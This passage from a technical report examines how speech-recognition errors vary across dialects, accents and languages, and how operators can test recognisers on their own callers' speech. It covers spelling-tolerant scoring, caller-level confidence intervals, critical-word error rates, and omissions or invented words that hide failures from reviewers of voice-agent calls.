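*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. It compared the effects of dropping the last consonant in words like "test" and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Dropping the consonant mostly caused errors in that word, while leaving out the verb did more to raise the error rate of the whole utterance. When both features occurred together, their effects added up. The study found no sign that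 either feature made the other's effect worse, though the data can't exclude a moderate interaction. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors from each feature did not reliably shrink. Some of the interviews date from the 1960s, so the absolute error rates would be a poor guide to those on modern calls.

It is harder to say whether the wider accent gap is closing. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English, mostly from second-language speakers. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against standard southern British English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream American English. The gap narrowed significantly over time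 in only two of the eight sets. The WER for a minority accent sometimes jumped by as much as 65 points from one recogniser to the next.

Metzger and colleagues reasonably conclude that the gap is not reliably shrinking, but it may be shrinking in more than two of the sets. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to count as significant, so the test would miss a slow improvement. The jumps partly reflect the mixture of developers, since the next recogniser in the series often came from another company. A new recogniser that does better on American English may do much worse on the accents of the people who call, so an operator who switches should test again.

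GigaSpeechBench also covers accented English, where the lowest word error rates are 7.0% for Indian, 10.8% for Filipino, 12.4% for Singaporean, 13.0% for Chinese, 15.3% for Japanese and 23.7% for Scottish accents. The Scottish result is the worst, so being a native speaker evidently doesn't guarantee a good transcript. The test has no standard accent for comparison, and the topics and recordings differ, so the order may not hold elsewhere. Individual products can also do unusually badly on a particular accent. Microsoft's Azure got 33% of words wrong in Indian English, while several other products got 7% to 9% wrong.

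### Why recognisers fail on dialects

Missing data is the obvious cause. Sullivan and colleagues note that some of the largest transcribed collections of Arabic consist mostly of Modern Standard Arabic, which is used in news broadcasts but not in everyday conversation. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open text collections used to train language models. Tests have a similar gap. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations of English in developers' own reports gave any consideration to accents. A developer can therefore make a recogniser worse for Vietnamese speakers of English without noticing.

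A recogniser trained on a standard language also tends to replace dialect words with standard ones. *Dialect Matters* (Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) shows this for Garhwali, a language of the Indian Himalayas that uses the same script as Hindi. The team selected the words in the reference transcripts that a Hindi spellchecker flagged as unknown. A recogniser trained on Hindi got 4% of these right and turned 37% into real Hindi words. Another model, which the team trained on Garhwali, got 35% right but still turned about 23% into Hindi words. Its overall WER was 49%. These substitutions are worse for a reviewer than gibberish because they don't look like errors.

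Inconsistent spelling makes dialects harder to learn and to score. The Garhwali transcripts spell the English word "photo" in several ways, so the model had no single form to learn. Word boundaries cause similar problems. The Garhwali model left out 438 spaces and added 289. A missing space counts as one character error in CER but usually as two word errors in WER, because one word is wrong and another is missing.

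It is unclear how much of a high WER comes from spelling alone. In the Tunisian contest, Sullivan and colleagues treated all spellings of one Arabic letter, the hamza, as equal. This lowered the WER of the top five teams by only 0.3 points, about 2% of their errors. Spelling accounts for at least that share, since other spelling variations still counted as errors. Scoring that accepts variant spellings can measure the full share for a particular dialect.

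Across Indian languages, Dhasmana and colleagues found that WER was higher where a larger share of the distinct words in the transcripts appeared only once. They take such words as a sign of inconsistent spelling. The correlation is strong (0.71), but scarce data may explain part of it, because short texts also have a larger share of these words, and the languages with the largest shares tend to have the least text.

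Callers who switch languages add a further problem. Some recognisers work better if the operator sets the language in advance. With Omnilingual ASR, setting the language cut the CER on one collection from about 12% to 8%, mainly by preventing output in the wrong language or alphabet. For a caller who starts in isiZulu and finishes in English, any single setting is wrong for part of the call. Most of the tests provide little evidence on switching. The annotators for GigaSpeechBench transcribed only the target language and discarded segments that were mainly in another, although the Filipino material includes a set with natural switching into English. Muchai and colleagues leave switching to future work.

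### Does the related standard language help?

Operators rarely have much transcribed dialect speech, so they may want to train on the nearest large language instead. Using spontaneous speech from people describing pictures, Dhasmana and colleagues compared models trained on dialects alone with models trained on dialects plus a larger related language. They tested both on a dialect absent from the training data.

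| Test dialect | Dialects only: hours, WER, CER | With a larger language: hours, WER, CER |
|---|---|---|
| Jaipuri | 7.2 h, 30.1%, 16.2% | 16.8 h, 30.9%, 15.1% |
| Thethi | 15.6 h, 35.3%, 14.7% | 50.6 h, 41.2%, 13.2% |
| Haryanvi | 1.7 h, 51.3%, 26.7% | 101.7 h, 93.0%, 145.2% |

The team concludes that a small amount of dialect speech works at least as well as a large amount of speech in the standard language. The WER results support this in all three cases, but by CER, adding the larger language helped slightly for Jaipuri and Thethi. The CER of 145% for Haryanvi suggests that the training run may have failed, so it is weak evidence that 100 hours of mostly Hindi speech do harm.

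Across the study, models did better on languages closely related to the one they were trained on, and better on dialects if they were trained on a dialect. Both effects were modest. An operator who can pay for ten hours of transcription should probably choose recordings in the callers' dialect. Adding existing Hindi recordings is worth trying, provided somebody checks the result on real speech.

### Where transcripts are already good enough to read

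The best argument for relying on text is that speech recognition is improving quickly. Whisper large-v3 was a leading multilingual recogniser at the end of 2023. Two years later, Keren and colleagues at Meta compared it with their largest model on languages that Whisper covers. Across 81 languages in FLEURS, the average character error rate (CER) was 22.6% for Whisper and 5.6% for Meta's model. Across 76 languages in Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, the averages were 55.6% and 6.4%. A few languages that Whisper transcribes very badly inflate its averages, but Meta's model still did better in 65 of the 81 FLEURS languages.

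Some of that gain is real progress, but some probably arises because Meta's model had trained on other recordings from the same collections as the test. When the team left FLEURS out of the training of a smaller model, that model's CER on FLEURS rose from 12% to 21%.

A small amount of training data can now also make transcription much more accurate. Keren and colleagues further trained their smallest model on single languages, using five to ten hours of speech for each. The character error rate (CER) fell from 10.4% to 2.9% for Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany, and from 44% to 19% for Ahlon, spoken in Togo. The training took about an hour on 32 graphics processors, which a regulator or a mid-sized company could rent.

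A good recogniser now produces transcripts of spontaneous speech in Vietnamese, Thai, Korean, Cantonese and Indian English that a reviewer can generally follow. Transcripts of Syrian Arabic, Indonesian, and English with a Filipino, Singaporean or Chinese accent are nearly as good. Reviewers can use all of these to search calls by topic or see what a caller mainly wanted. Transcripts of Moroccan Arabic, Gan and Garhwali are not yet good enough for this, and there is too little published evidence from ordinary conversation to judge most African languages.

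Speech recognisers are still weak on specialist words, even in the languages they handle best. Tu and colleagues scored technical terms and names separately. In English, the best recogniser for each subject got 10% of them wrong in finance, 12% in medicine and 13% in law.

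## Testing the recogniser on the callers' own speech

Published tests can rule a recogniser out, but only a test on an operator's own calls shows how accurately it transcribes that operator's callers. Most of the work in such a test is listening. Somebody has to draw calls at random, label the language and dialect of each by ear, have two native speakers transcribe them, decide which spellings count as correct, and score the recogniser separately for each group of callers.

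Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) describe a good model for such a test in *Vimarsha*. They ran ten recognisers on about 100 hours of speech in the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. About 43 hours are field recordings of roughly 5,100 speakers in 356 districts, who read aloud, answered prompts and talked to each other by phone. The other 56 hours come from YouTube.

The team wanted to remove two biases. Most test recordings are clean, which lowers the word error rate (WER). Most tests also accept only one spelling of each word, which raises the WER by counting other correct spellings as errors. A published WER of 20% may therefore be too low for calls from a bus station and too high for a language whose spelling varies, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

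### Drawing and labelling the calls

The sample should come from all recorded calls in a chosen period, including the noisy, abandoned and very short ones. One call per caller is enough, and two minutes from a random point in it will do.

The test should include short turns, because callers give voice agents a lot of short answers and recognisers make more errors on them. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages. Amazon's recogniser got 10% of the words wrong in utterances longer than five seconds and 19% in those shorter than two.

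Listeners then label each clip with its language, its dialect and whether the caller switches languages. The caller's location is a poor substitute for these labels. In Voice of India, the best systems get 17% to 18% of words wrong in Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, but error rates are 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, far to the south. An operator who labelled calls by region would mislabel these callers as Tamil speakers. Automatic language identification is no more reliable if the software was trained on little speech in the dialect.

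Testing rare groups requires more listening. If one caller in twenty speaks the dialect in question, finding 40 such callers means labelling about 800 clips, which takes four or five hours at 20 seconds a clip.

### Transcribing each call twice

The two transcribers should work separately, because their disagreement shows how much of a recogniser's apparent error could come from the reference transcript. The disagreement is small for clear English. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a WER of 2.6% between two human transcripts of the same 100 clips. For Ikema Miyakoan, an endangered language of southern Japan, *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026) reports a difference of 46% between two annotators, largely because the spelling isn't standardised. A recogniser could match one of those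 annotators perfectly and still get a WER of about 46% against the other.

Transcribers need written rules before they start. The rules in *VAANI* (2026), from a project that collects Indian speech, forbid paraphrasing and correcting grammar, and require separate marks for words the listener can't understand and words the recording has lost. They also exclude any segment in which more than a quarter of the words are marked this way. An overseer should count these segments rather than exclude them, since no transcript will help with a call that a native speaker can't follow.

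The rules must also specify whether to keep stutters, repetitions and false starts. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 recognisers on stuttered speech and found that they ranked differently when scored against a word-for-word reference than against a tidied one. For oversight, a word-for-word reference is safer because it keeps callers' self-corrections.

Giving transcribers a machine draft to correct saves time, but the draft should not come from a recogniser under test, because people tend to leave a spelling or a doubtful word alone if it looks plausible. Voice of India may show this effect. Its team used Indic Conformer, an open-source recogniser, to write the drafts in four languages, and then tested it along with the others. It came within two points of Sarvam Audio, the best system overall, in those four languages, but was between 3 and 15 points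 behind in the other eleven. The pattern is suspicious, although the team had several rounds of checking and there may be another explanation, such as more training data in those four languages.

Transcription takes longer in languages that few people write. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports that professionals typically take three to six hours to transcribe an hour of English. For Bambara, which millions of Malians speak but few write, correcting a machine draft took about 30 hours per hour of audio under supervision and 36 when the transcribers worked at home, with power cuts. Two minutes each from 40 callers is 80 minutes of audio, so two Bambara transcribers who each covered the whole sample would need about 80 hours in total. An operator who can't pay for that much work could have the second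 person transcribe only a random part of the sample, as the radio team did.

### Scoring against a set of accepted spellings

Vimarsha's reference for each clip is a chain of positions with one or more accepted forms at each. Its scoring method comes from Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*. An English example is easier to follow. A caller says:

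"My chequebook was not there at ten"

and the recogniser writes:

"my cheque book was now there at 10"

1. Several recognisers transcribe the clip, and software lines up their outputs with the human transcript. Where they differ, it collects the different versions as candidates. Here it might collect "chequebook", "cheque book" and "checkbook" at one position, "not" and "now" at another, and "ten" and "10" at a third.
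2. A native speaker listens, strikes out the candidates that are wrong and adds any that are missing. A second one checks the result. They keep all the spellings of "chequebook" and both forms of the number, but they strike out "now", because it is a different word.
3. The scorer compares the recogniser's text with every route through the chain and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The best match is "my cheque book was not there at 10".
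4. The scorer counts errors against that version. Only "now" is wrong, so the spelling-tolerant WER is one in eight, or 12.5%.

The count against the single original transcript would be four errors in seven words (57%): two for splitting "chequebook", one for the numeral and one for "now". The tolerant score removes the first three, which are harmless, and keeps the error on "now", which matters.

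In tests on real speech, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues found that accepting variant spellings lowered one recogniser's error rate by an average of 6.3 points across 22 Indian languages, and from 30.1% to 16.0% in Malayalam. In Tamil, it also reduced that recogniser's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro from 17 points to 4, so most of the apparent gap was due to spelling.

The method depends on what the native speakers accept. A recogniser trained on Hindi tends to turn Garhwali words into Hindi ones, and if several recognisers do so, the Hindi word will appear as a plausible candidate. Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, recommend checking the reference wherever many recognisers make the same apparent mistake, and they found real annotation errors in Russian this way. In a dialect, though, the recognisers may share a fault, so someone has to listen to the recording again before accepting the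 majority's version.

Sedukhin and Kostin also provide a wildcard for speech that nobody can make out. It matches any words without counting as an error. This is fair to the recogniser, but heavy use lowers the WER a lot, so an overseer who uses wildcards should report how much of the audio they cover.

### Vimarsha's results on difficult audio

The best recognisers in Vimarsha got about 10% to 15% of words wrong on the field recordings and 27% to 34% wrong on the YouTube audio. Amazon's was close to the best on the field recordings, with an error rate of 12.2%, but its rate rose to 36.8% on YouTube. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe rose from 35.8% to 89.0%, which is too high for a usable transcript.

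These figures don't predict the error rate on an ordinary noisy call, because the team picked the YouTube clips for difficulty. They kept a clip if three recognisers disagreed strongly about it, or if a sound classifier detected something like noise or laughter. An operator can still use the clips as a stress test. If two recognisers do equally well on quiet calls, the one that makes fewer errors on difficult calls is the better choice. On clips with screaming, three systems had a WER above 90% and three were near 40%, and those may be the calls a reviewer most wants to read.

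Indic Conformer came first on both kinds of audio. An independent test of the ranking would be useful, because Indic Conformer comes from AI4Bharat, the Indian research lab behind Vimarsha, and some of the team work for Sarvam AI, which sells two of the other leading systems. The large drop on difficult audio is less open to doubt, since their own systems showed it too.

### Reporting each group separately

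Suppose 80% of callers have a WER of 12% and the other 20% have one of 50%. If everyone talks equally long, the overall figure is

0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 50% = 19.6%

A manager who sees an overall WER of 19.6% may reasonably decide that the transcripts are usable, and for 80% of callers they are. For the other 20%, half the words are wrong. If those callers speak less and contribute only 10% of the words, the overall WER falls to 15.8%, even though their transcripts are no more accurate.

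The results should therefore give, for each language and dialect, the word error rate, the number of callers it is based on, and the share of callers for whom the recogniser got more than half the words wrong. Overall figures are useful for budgeting, but not for deciding whose calls reviewers can judge from transcripts.

Geography can matter as much as language. Indic Conformer's WER in Vimarsha ranged from 4.6% in Bharuch, Gujarat, to 54.9% in Koppal, northern Karnataka. The field recordings average only 14 speakers per district, and the team gives no margins of error, so chance probably exaggerates the two extremes. But the neighbouring districts of Gadag and Dharwad also had rates of about 50%, against 18% in Hassan, in the south of the same state. A few unusual speakers are unlikely to explain such high rates in three adjoining districts.

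### Margins of error that count callers

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change with a different sample. The usual method is the bootstrap. A program draws a new sample at random from the original, with repeats allowed, calculates its WER, and does this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these WERs form the interval.

Many testers calculate a confidence interval by resampling utterances. This makes the interval too narrow, because utterances from one person share an accent, a phone and a way of talking. If a recogniser makes many errors on a caller's first sentence, it will probably make many on the next twenty, and those twenty add little information about other callers.

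Take a toy test with four callers, who each speak ten utterances of ten words. For three of them the recogniser gets one word wrong in every utterance, and for the fourth it gets five wrong. That makes 80 errors in 400 words, or 20%. If the program draws 40 utterances at a time, about a quarter will always come from the fourth caller, and the 95% interval is roughly 15% to 26%. If it draws four callers at a time and takes all their utterances together, the fourth caller may be missing or may appear several times:

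| Times the fourth caller is drawn | WER | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 42% |
| 2 | 30% | 21% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.4% |

The interval is now 10% to 40%. This is very wide, but the width is justified because a test with four callers can't show whether people like the fourth are rare or common.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated the errors of two recognisers on 3,000 utterances, so they knew the true difference between them. The utterances were in groups of 30 with correlated errors. With the strongest correlation they tried, the 95% intervals from resampling individual utterances contained the true difference only 41% of the time. Resampling whole groups raised this to 96%. On two sets of real recordings, resampling groups gave intervals about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as resampling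 utterances did.

For the same money, two minutes from each of 40 callers is far more useful than 20 minutes from each of four. When comparing two recognisers, the program should use the same sample of callers for both. If the log doesn't identify callers, the phone number will usually do, and *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) offers a statistical way to infer which utterances to group together. With fewer than about 20 callers in a group, even this interval is likely to be too narrow, so it is better to call the result provisional and find more callers.

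### A second score for the words that matter

A test for oversight also needs a score that covers only the words essential to a reviewer. The critical-word error rate is the number of critical items that the recogniser missed, changed or added, divided by the number in the reference transcript. If the callers said 200 critical items, and the recogniser missed or changed 30 of them and added 6, the rate is 18%.

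| Kind of item | Example | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I did not agree" | The negation disappears, or a new one appears |
| Number | "fifteen" | Any other value ("15" is correct) |
| Name | A doctor or a street | Anything outside the accepted spellings |
| Medicine | "insulin glargine" | Any part of the name is wrong |
| Distress | "I can't go on" | The expression is lost or becomes harmless |
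| Consent | "Yes, go ahead" | The answer is missing or reversed |

The overseer should write the word list before seeing any machine transcripts, because otherwise it is too easy to leave out words the recogniser got wrong. A word list isn't always enough, though. In isiZulu, negation is part of the verb, so the transcribers have to mark each negated verb in the reference transcripts. They also have to mark expressions of distress, because people often use euphemisms.

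*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) scores transcripts of English medical speech using a fixed list of 19,373 terms. The scorer treats a name of several words as one item, so a transcript that has "insulin lispro" instead of "insulin glargine" gets no credit for "insulin". A fixed list gives the same result every time, but the scorer ignores any term that isn't on it, without warning. When Behling checked the list against the drugs that one Canadian province pays for, it included 79% of the ingredient names.

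The critical-word score can move independently of WER because critical words are rare. In a set of mock medical consultations that Behling used, medical terms make up 2.7% of the words, so a recogniser could get every one of them wrong and add less than three points to its WER. Conversely, on the same recordings, a recogniser built for doctors' dictation had more than twice the WER of a general one (42.8% against 20.2%), but their error rates on medical terms were almost equal (24.5% and 25.2%).

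The same is true in other languages and subjects. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested recognisers on nearly 11,000 real voice queries to a farm advice service. In Hindi, Google's recogniser had the lowest WER, at 16.2%, but its error rate was 24.5% when farming terms were given more weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with background speakers removed, had a WER of 18.5% and a weighted error rate of 13.3%. One typical error turned *gehun* (wheat) into *gaon* (village).

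Speech recognisers have trouble with sums of money even in a widely spoken language such as Spanish. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, played recorded lines to three voice agents that haggle over freight rates. Two cascaded agents had WERs of 6.0% and 4.9%, but got about 13% of the amounts wrong. The third, which used GPT-Live, had a WER of 1.5% and got 2.9% of the amounts wrong. All the lines came from one man with a headset, so the results may not apply to other callers, but in this test all three agents had a clearly higher error rate on amounts than on words overall.

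Noise can also corrupt critical words while adding few errors elsewhere. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added steady background noise to mock consultations in English and had a language model write clinical notes from the transcripts. WER rose by only 0.71 points, but the share of unsafe notes nearly doubled. In one example from their noise tests, the word "don't" was lost from "I don't see that larger circular rash".

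Some published scores for critical words also count errors in the words around them. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) reports separate results for numbers and names in African languages, but calculates WER over every word of the sentences that contain them. A wrong number in a 15-word sentence therefore adds less than seven points to that sentence's WER, the same as any other wrong word.

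Critical words are rare, so scoring a recogniser on them requires more speech and a wider margin of error. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares performance on names and other words for 12 recognisers and settings. All 12 did worse on names, by 0.6 to 9.7 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for only five.

Experts could instead judge how much harm each error does. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to rate 298 errors this way, some of them from live calls between patients and a voice agent. WER was a poor guide to the clinicians' ratings. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 79% of the time, mostly because they disagreed about which errors were harmless and which were slightly harmful. A list is cruder, but two people can apply it and get the same answer.

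### Health advice in Twi, Ewe and Dagbani

*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) tests recognisers for a Ghanaian service that advises young people on sexual and reproductive health. It compares Bible recordings, the main source of transcribed speech in these languages, with recordings about health. The table gives the word error rate (WER) of a recogniser trained for each language.

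| Language | Bible | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Twi | 53.6% | 62.2% |
| Ewe | 60.8% | 64.0% |
| Dagbani | 74.6% | 56.4% |

Moore and colleagues describe a persistent gap between religious and health speech, but in Dagbani the health recordings were easier to transcribe. Each figure comes from 50 clips and has no margin of error, so the three-point difference in Ewe could well be chance. The table does show that all three recognisers get more than half the words wrong in either subject, at least by a score that accepts only one spelling.

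Users nevertheless liked the live service, KasaHealth. Fifty people tried it over five days in May 2026, and 92% of them said they would recommend it. Moore and colleagues report "100% chat approval", meaning that all 26 health chats users rated got a thumbs-up. Even if those chats were a random sample, 26 out of 26 would be compatible with one user in ten being dissatisfied. Only one of the 26 was in Ewe. Users gave Ewe translations one thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down.

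KasaHealth runs on the production recognisers of Ghana NLP, the group behind the service. Moore and colleagues don't specify how these relate to the ones in the table. Even if they are the same, the good ratings don't contradict the high error rates, because a language model can often guess the question from a few correct words, and a teenager who asks about contraception may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. When asked about the transcripts themselves, 35 of the 50 rated them good or excellent. The testing also turned up English health terms with no local equivalent. User ratings are worth collecting because they show whether people will use a service, but they can't replace having someone who speaks Ewe compare the transcripts with the recordings.

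### Signs of a bad test

A vendor may offer its own results instead. Any of these should make a buyer ask for the recordings and run the test again:

- **The speakers read aloud or aren't real.** In Vimarsha, Gemini 3 Pro got about 22% of words wrong in read speech and 39% in conversation. Synthetic voices can be easier still. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) reports WERs of 8% to 17% on synthetic Nigerian English and 29% on real Nigerian speakers, though the two groups said different things.
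- **Nobody labelled the dialects.** A single figure for "Arabic" or "Hindi" may come almost entirely from speakers of the standard variety, and without labels nobody can check.
- **The scorer accepts one spelling.** The error rate will probably be too high, which sounds like a safe mistake, but it also favours whichever recogniser happens to share the transcriber's habits.
- **The calls are ones that machines transcribe well.** This can happen without any intent to cheat. The Voice of India team discarded audio that language-identification software considered mislabelled, and segments that scored badly for sound quality. Even in what remained, ElevenLabs' WER rose from 15% in the clearest quarter of the audio to 25% in the worst, so the discarded segments would probably have been worse still. Awobade and colleagues listened again to clips on which their best model did unusually badly, and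 dropped about 10% of the collection for bad audio or mismatched transcripts. Fixing a wrong transcript is good practice, but bad audio is part of the job, and a fair check would also include some of the clips on which the model did well.

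## How transcription errors hide failures from a reviewer

A reviewer often decides from a few words whether a call went wrong. The word error rate (WER) doesn't measure whether the recogniser got those words right, or whether its mistakes are easy to notice. Two recognisers with the same WER can therefore hide very different numbers of failures.

### The telling words disappear

Suppose a man disputes a card payment with a bank's voice agent. He says, "My son took the card. I never agreed." The speech recogniser drops the word "never" and produces "my son took the card I agreed". The agent refuses a refund, and a reviewer who sees only the transcript will think the refusal was correct.

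The evidence here is three words long: "I never agreed". If every word had the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a phrase of k words would survive intact with probability

(1 − WER)^k

| Words in the phrase | 5% WER | 20% WER | 34% WER | 50% WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 13% | 3% |

The best downloadable speech recognisers have a word error rate (WER) of about 34% in a typical African language, so they would get all three of the man's words right less than a third of the time.

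The formula is a crude guide, partly because real errors cluster. *Beyond Word Error Rate* gives the example of an eleven-sentence message with a WER of 9%, which could mean one wrong word in every eleven or one whole sentence missing from an otherwise perfect transcript. If the errors are evenly spaced, a three-word phrase has about a 27% chance of containing one. If they all fall in one sentence, the chance is only 9%, lower than the formula suggests, but a phrase in that sentence is lost entirely.

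Readers can also correct some errors from context. A reader who sees "I never a greed" will guess what the man said. Callers also repeat themselves. If he says the phrase twice, the chance that at least one copy is transcribed correctly at a 34% WER rises from 29% to 49%. But recognisers tend to do worse on names, amounts and medical terms than on ordinary words, so a phrase containing one is less likely to be transcribed correctly than its length suggests. The formula shows how quickly the odds fall, but it can't replace testing the monitor on real calls.

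### The wrong word fits

Readers can notice a garbled word, but some transcription errors leave no visible sign. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) counted how often this happens in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. They examined all 1,341 errors that CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, made in about 65 minutes of speech by 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each man had his own microphone in a quiet room, so the sound was much better than on most phone calls, but about 10% of the transcript was still wrong.

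Most of the errors (59%) were substitutions, and the team judged that 88.5% of these changed the meaning. In 26.5% of substitutions (roughly 210 errors, or three per minute of speech), the meaning changed even though the new words made sense in context and sounded like the old ones. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and a remark about Urdu lessons in Bradford became "You can do it in Brazil". The recogniser also swapped one pronoun for another 17 times in passages that were otherwise correct, such as "both of you" for "both of us", which could decide a dispute about who agreed to what.

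About half of the substitutions made no sense in context, so an attentive reader could tell that something was wrong. Many of the others probably didn't matter for oversight, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that". But the transcript looked more certain than it should have. The researchers themselves couldn't make out 69 passages, yet the recogniser produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

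The judgments are subjective, and the sample is small, with only 13 men and one recogniser. The true share of plausible errors may well be higher, though, because errors that look and sound right are the easiest to overlook. The team made its reference transcripts by correcting the recogniser's own output, and several errors escaped the first rounds of checking even though the researchers were trained in phonetics.

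In a dialect, the plausible word often comes from the standard language, as when a recogniser turned Garhwali words into Hindi ones.

### Speech goes missing

A woman calling a benefits office might lower her voice when her partner comes into the room and ask the agent not to ring back on that number. If the agent then promises to ring back, and the recogniser leaves out her quiet request, the promise will look helpful to a reviewer reading the transcript.

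Recognisers differ a lot in how many words they leave out. *Beyond Word Error Rate* compares eleven live systems, tested in October and November 2026. On ordinary English messages, Zoom's Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same word error rate, at 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, the rates rose to 34.7% for Zoom's system and 8.8% for OpenAI's. Zoom's left out 28% of the whispered words, and OpenAI's left out 1%. Those recordings came from one person, but a second test on whispered speech from 107 people had similar results. Four systems left out between 7% and 31% of the words, while six others left out under 2%.

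Many voice products run a speech detector before the recogniser to remove silence. If the detector mistakes speech for silence, the recogniser never receives it. Adding such a detector raised Whisper's WER on the whispered messages from 10% to 51%.

The language setting can make transcripts even worse when callers mix languages. The same researchers made 400 recordings by joining two clips in different languages. They counted a language as lost if fewer than 20% of its words appeared in the transcript. With only English selected, Google's Gemini, Deepgram's recogniser and the researchers' own copy of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings. With both languages selected, they still lost it in 33% to 46%. Three other systems lost it in at most 20%, even with only English selected.

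The rates could be different for natural code-switching, because these recordings switch language between sentences and may use different speakers for the two halves. There is still an obvious risk when a caller says hello in English and then explains the problem in isiZulu, because the transcript may contain only the greeting and the agent's replies. In some cases, the recogniser replaced the missing part with an English translation, so a reviewer would not know that the caller had switched languages.

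Transcripts can omit long passages even when the audio is good. In the Bradford and Leicester recordings, Harrington and colleagues found one gap of eleven seconds, or around 50 words. A plain transcript joins the text on either side of such a gap without marking it, but a reviewer can look for gaps if the log keeps a time for each word.

### Words that nobody said

Suppose an agent reads out the terms of a loan and asks the caller to agree. The caller stays silent, but a bus goes past and the recogniser transcribes the noise as "yes". A reviewer who checks the transcript for consent will see a "yes" that the caller never said.

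Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to invented text with their paper *Careless Whisper*. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short recordings of English interviews through Whisper, and 1.4% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences nobody spoke. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or gave somebody a false medical condition. After one man's remark about a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added that someone had "killed a number of people". A safety monitor would probably flag that, and reviewers who keep seeing false alarms may stop taking the monitor seriously.

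The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, and 1.2% for other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suggest it could also be higher for other people who hesitate a lot, including the very old and those speaking a second language.

Those figures are out of date. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had reliably produced invented text still did so, probably because of an update. The team ran the same recordings through products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

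*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) had people mark invented text in the output of seven recognisers, three of them from Nvidia. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. The clips came from company earnings calls and were chosen because the recognisers disagreed most on them, so these figures don't show how often invention happens on ordinary calls. The listed inventions include "okay" and "yeah" for all seven recognisers and "yes" for six, and none of these words looks odd in a transcript of a business call. Inventions also appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6%, so a good score for a call doesn't rule them out.

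Background sound strongly affects how often Whisper invents words. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3, without the filters that operators often add, on audio that contained no speech. It wrote words for 62% of the clips of room noise and 97% of the clips of music, so it may also invent words when a call has hold music. Zolkepli also searched transcripts for two obvious signs of invention: long repetitions, and words where a speech detector found no speech. These signs appeared in 0.4% of clips from conference calls and 55% of clips from noisy YouTube videos. The call figure is probably too low, since a short invented "yes" over real speech would show neither sign.

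Newer designs also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, three recent Chinese recognisers, wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two audio-language models as transcribers. The models rarely invented text for European Parliament speeches, but did so in up to 20% of cases on CALLHOME, a collection of phone conversations. An automatic rule based on error scores labelled most of the CALLHOME cases, so some of those counted as invented text may just be very bad transcripts.

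Developers can train a recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking, but it may then leave out real speech. A version of Whisper adapted for Malay wrote words for only 17% of Zolkepli's room-noise clips. But it also recovered only 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the model it was adapted from, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated something. These omissions make it a poor choice for oversight, because a reviewer needs to find callers who say things like "no, no, no". Zolkepli got a better balance by training Whisper on audio without speech and on synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, although it still wrote words for nearly half of a larger set of recordings without any voices.

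### The agent and the monitor make the same mistake

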